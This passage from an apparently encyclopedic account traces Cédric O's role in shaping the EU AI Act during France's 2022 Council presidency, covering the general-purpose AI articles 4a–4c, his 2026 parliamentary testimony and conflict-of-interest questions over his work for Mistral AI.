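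O's side had less evidence, which was part of its case for more trials. The same parliamentary report found that French trials had been very limited and that firm conclusions were difficult to draw from them. More trials could have shown how often a system picks out the wrong person, or whether it finds missing children faster than officers do. But the CNIL objected to the loss of anonymity in public, which even a system that made no mistakes would cause, so trials could not have answered its objection.

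A report from the 2021–22 session of the Sénat, the upper house, supported both a ban and trials. It proposed prohibiting live biometric surveillance in public with very few exceptions, particularly at demonstrations and near places of worship. Any experiments would need a specific law, and a person would always have to check the results. Trials under such a law would have given O's argument a stronger legal basis than trials arranged by individual cities.

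In May 2023, a year after O left office, France became the first EU country to legalise algorithmic video surveillance, in which software analyses camera images. A later bill in the Assemblée nationale criticises that decision in terms much like La Quadrature's and warns that it could lead to facial recognition.

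## The AI Act under the French Council presidency, January to June 2022

When France took over the Council presidency in January 2022, O's priorities were two other digital laws: the Digital Services Act, on online content, and the Digital Markets Act, on the power of the largest platforms. He had promised deputies in November 2021 that France would complete both, and the Assemblée nationale records that he called them priorities of the presidency. He repeated the aim to the European Parliament's internal market committee on 25 January. He also referred to the AI Act, but the European Parliament (2022) gives no further detail.

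This order made sense because governments and the Parliament were already negotiating the final wording of the two platform laws, whereas the Council had not yet redrafted most of the AI Act. Negotiators reached provisional deals on both platform laws by the end of April, and O later said he had closed those talks himself.

### O before the Parliament's AI committee

On 10 February 2022, O appeared before the Parliament's special committee on AI. He said Europe faced a "dilemma of two contradictory challenges" because it had to catch up with the United States and China but also needed laws that addressed people's fears of the technology. He called the Commission's proposal "balanced" and promised that the presidency would move it forward in the Council. According to the VPH Institute's *AIDA Committee meeting* (2022), a summary by a medical research network, he wanted Europe to move quickly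 and to regulate by level of risk, with the same rules everywhere.

On facial recognition, he also said that some intelligence and public order matters fell under the sovereignty of states, according to *Highlights from the Past Week*, a digest from the German internet industry association eco. He thought the notion of facial recognition got in the way of a debate about which uses were really risky.

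This is the clearest record of O's own views on the AI Act while in office. His point about sovereignty matches France's November 2021 comments to the Council, which asked for national security to be expressly excluded. His complaint about the term "facial recognition" was fair, since the term covers both unlocking a phone and scanning a crowd. But neither remark shows what he would have let the police do.

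### How the Council's text took shape

On the day of the hearing, national officials were discussing a French redraft of Articles 16–29, according to Statewatch (2022), a civil liberties group. The work ran from the previous presidency, Slovenia's, to the following one, the Czech Republic's:

- **30 November 2021:** Slovenia presents a redraft of Articles 1–7, on scope, definitions, bans and the classification of high-risk systems.
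- **January to May 2022:** France redrafts Articles 8–85 in stages and, in April, reworks the provisions on policing across the whole text.
- **16 May:** France issues a progress report for the digital ministers' meeting of 3 June.
- **20 May:** O leaves the government.
- **15 June:** France circulates a consolidated text.
- **6 December:** The Council adopts its common position under the Czech presidency.

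Most governments had sent France written comments and suggested wording by the end of January, and the presidency needed a draft that enough of the 27 member states could accept. A clause in a French compromise text therefore does not prove that France wanted it, and is even weaker evidence of O's own opinion. But the chair chooses which suggestions to take up, so matches between the drafts and France's earlier requests may reflect French preferences.

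### What the French drafts changed

The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2022), which the French presidency wrote, describes many of the duties for high-risk systems as now "less stringent or burdensome". The companies that make such systems benefited most. The Commission had wanted their training data to be free of errors, which nobody could guarantee for, say, ten years of hiring records. The French text required the data to be free of errors only as far as possible, and required companies to manage only the risks they could reasonably reduce while developing a system. The presidency acknowledged that some duties might conflict, for example when a more accurate system needs more personal data.

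According to eco, however, the redraft of Articles 16–29 gave providers more extensive duties to document their systems and cooperate with the organisations that used them. It also made a foreign provider's European representative jointly liable for a defective system, which helped those who bought AI from outside the EU.

Small firms received several concessions, including simpler technical documentation and a lower ceiling on fines. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French Presidency of EU Council specifies amount of fines applicable* gives the maximum for small and medium-sized firms and start-ups as 3% of worldwide turnover, half the general rate. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would have risked a fine of at most €60,000.

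Micro-enterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, no longer needed a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and checking a product. The presidency considered this one of the main costs for such firms. They still had to manage risks, monitor their AI systems after sale and report serious incidents.

The French version gave national governments more influence over the European AI Board, the body that would coordinate enforcement. The Commission had planned to chair the Board, but in the French version a member state's representative took the chair. Independent experts joined the governments' representatives, and the Board could advise on changes to the list of high-risk uses. France also proposed giving governments more time, with the Act applying 36 months after it entered into force instead of 24.

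The changes on testing were closest to what O had argued for since 2019. Companies in a regulatory sandbox could test their systems in real conditions. Separate provisions also allowed companies to test high-risk systems outside a sandbox without a regulator's supervision, subject to conditions. In June the presidency withdrew its earlier proposal for a new legal basis for collecting personal data in sandboxes. The consolidated draft, also titled *Text de compromis de la présidence* (Council of the EU, 2022), explains that a court might have found the proposal incompatible with the GDPR.

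The police gained more latitude. In urgent cases, they could start using a high-risk system that had not passed its assessment and ask for authorisation afterwards. They did not have to tell people about legally permitted emotion recognition in criminal investigations, and they could enter less information about their systems in the EU's public database.

On policing, the match with French wishes is fairly close. In November 2021, France had asked for protection of sensitive police information and for an exception to the rule on prior assessment. But other governments also wanted more freedom for the police, while some wanted stricter limits. The presidency listed the subject among those that still needed work.

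### Articles 4a–4c on general-purpose AI

The Commission's proposal did not mention general-purpose AI. The duties it imposed depended on a system's intended purpose. Since a model that can do many things has no single purpose, the duties fell on whoever put it to a high-risk use. A small company that licensed OpenAI's GPT-3 through Microsoft's cloud and used it to build a tool for ranking job applicants would have had to vouch for training data it had never seen. Slovenia's draft confirmed this arrangement in a new Article 52a, under which selling a general-purpose system did not in itself bring any duties.

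On 13 May 2022, a week before O left office, the French presidency deleted Article 52a and proposed three articles in its place. Their wording is in the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) of that date.

Article 4a made general-purpose AI subject only to the Act's bans, its transparency rules and the duties in Article 4b. It applied even if a customer was going to train the model further.

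Article 4b covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. In the example, OpenAI would have had to manage risks, check its data, document the model, write instructions, and make the model accurate and secure. It would have assessed its own compliance and kept the documentation for ten years. It would also have had to give the maker of the hiring tool the information needed to comply, although it could have protected its trade secrets. It would not have had to design the model to keep logs or allow human oversight.

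Article 4c exempted a provider from the duties if it explicitly ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions. It had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the provider had good reason to expect misuse. A provider that learned of statistically significant misuse had to take steps to prevent further misuse.

The definition of general-purpose AI included systems released "as open source software", so a group that published a model free of charge had the same duties as a company that sold one. However, micro, small and medium-sized enterprises were exempt from Article 4b.

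*Inside Europe's fight for ethical AI*, a mid-2022 New Statesman article by Williams, quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who thought the French text a big improvement on Slovenia's but feared that the protection of trade secrets could make the duty to share information almost worthless. Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Act, objected to the self-assessment and the exemption for smaller firms, and wanted general-purpose AI to meet every requirement. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, complained instead that the duties would cost a great deal for little benefit, because most customers would never use these systems for anything high-risk.

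Article 4c was probably the weakest part. A lenient reading of its exception would let a provider avoid every duty with one sentence in its terms of use, while under a strict reading the exception would hardly ever apply, because the maker of a popular model could always expect some misuse.

The Council changed these articles before adopting its position in December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. The position, which the press release *Council of EU* (2022) summarises, still applied certain high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and specified the details in a later legal act.

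### O's account in 2026

On 13 May 2026, exactly four years after the date of Articles 4a–4c, O testified under oath to a committee of inquiry on France's digital dependence. According to the Assemblée nationale, he called the original version of the AI Act "très équilibrée" (very balanced) and said that its philosophy changed later. He said the European Commission decided that it urgently had to regulate large models after Elon Musk signed an open letter on AI risks. He dated the rules he opposes to September 2023, sixteen months after he left office.

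O objects to rules that depend on the computing power used to train a model. He thinks the law should regulate uses, or companies with very many users, because a powerful model may be used only to forecast the weather. He compared models to hammers, which no law regulates, although the law forbids hitting people with them. The committee's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike.

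The record supports him on the main point, since the French drafts of 2022 had no threshold for computing power. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reports one in the negotiations of December 2023, under which the law would automatically treat a model as "systemic" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. O's praise for the original proposal is also consistent with February 2022, when he called it "balanced".

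His account leaves out how early the Council began to regulate general-purpose AI. Articles 4a–4c put duties on the makers of models six months before ChatGPT, during the French presidency and while he was still in office. The duties applied if a model might be put to a high-risk use, even if no one had yet used it that way. This went some way towards regulating the technology itself, though a model's power alone did not trigger the duties.

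The wider dispute also began before September 2023. Members of the European Parliament were working on a *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023) in April of that year, and Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* describes general-purpose AI as a heatedly debated part of the deal they reached that spring.

The 2022 articles were stricter on open-source models than the law O criticises. They covered those models in full, while the final Act exempts them from some documentation duties unless they are systemic. O told the committee that rules on models hurt small new companies more than Mistral, which had raised a lot of money. The 2022 text exempted small and medium-sized firms from its duties on models, an exemption the final Act lacks. A company like Mistral in its first months would probably have qualified.

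His argument about the threshold is weaker, since few small companies can afford to train a model of that size, although he expects this to become easier. Companies whose models exceed the threshold have to notify the Commission. He was wrong to say that they must seek its authorisation.

O's claim that his positions had not changed "d'un iota" (by one iota) is too strong. He defended regulating AI according to its use both in office and afterwards. But in 2026 he wanted stricter rules for some high-risk AI, including products for children, even though his new company sells such products. In the position paper he signed for France in 2020, fourteen governments had preferred voluntary measures for most purposes, while accepting that some AI was high-risk. The two views are therefore compatible, but the emphasis is different.

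His work for Mistral AI has also led to accusations of a conflict of interest. O co-founded the company in April 2023, became a shareholder through his consultancy and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that Mistral lobbied fiercely for looser rules while negotiating a partnership with Microsoft. The PRAIRIE Institute, a French AI research centre, lists O as both a co-founder of Mistral and a member of the national committee of experts on AI. The *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* of the HATVP, France's authority for transparency in public life, had allowed him to work as a consultant, but barred him from approaching the economy and digital ministries until 20 May 2025. It also barred him from approaching ministers who had served alongside him until three years after they stopped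 working together. These conditions did not mention the EU institutions. Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) reports that the authority confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on him, but no published finding has come to light. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jean Maïa* (2026), the deputy Philippe Latombe raised the case, without naming O, as a possible conflict of interest with a risk that inside information would be reused. Maïa, the authority's president, answered that the case raised the question of whether the authority could enforce its conditions. When Chatelain told O that people speak differently for a state and for a company, he answered that his positions were unchanged and offered to send her quotations. His answer addresses the charge of inconsistency, but not the concern about inside knowledge, which a former minister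 can use without changing his positions.

### What remained in the law

The Council kept most of the French changes in December 2022, and many of them reached the Act that the EU adopted in 2024, often in a weaker form:

| French drafts, 2022 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Data free of errors as far as possible | Kept |
| Simpler documentation for small firms | Kept, with a standard form |
| AI Board of governments and independent experts, with a national chair | National chair kept; experts advise through separate bodies |
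| Fines for small firms capped at 3% of turnover | Small firms face the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage |
| Real-world testing outside sandboxes | Kept for the listed high-risk uses, with a regulator's approval and a time limit |
| Micro-enterprises exempt from quality management systems | They may meet some of the requirements in a simpler way |
| Urgent police use before authorisation | Kept; the police must stop if the authority refuses |
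| 36 months before the Act applies | 24 months for most rules, 36 for AI in products such as lifts and toys |
| General-purpose AI duties tied to possible high-risk use | Replaced by separate rules for models |

The start-up with a turnover of €2 million still faces a maximum fine of €60,000 for breaching the high-risk duties, because the Act limits its fine for those breaches to 3% of turnover.

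Little of Articles 4a–4c remains in the final Act. All makers of general-purpose models must now give information to the companies that build on them, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. This is close to the duty to cooperate in Article 4b. Part of Article 4c also remains. A provider that clearly forbids customers to turn its system into a high-risk one does not have to hand over its documentation if they do so anyway. But the duties for the most powerful models, such as testing them for serious risks and reporting incidents, have no equivalent in the French text.

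The high-risk duties that the French presidency spent most of its time on have yet to take effect. On the day of O's testimony, the governments' representatives in Brussels confirmed a deal with the Parliament to postpone them, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). The duties would apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the listed uses, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late. The deal also adjusts the rules on sandboxes and real-world testing. O told the committee that he regretted the delay, particularly for products used by children. The duties for the listed uses would now apply 40 months after the Act's entry into force, four months more than the French presidency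 had proposed in 2022.
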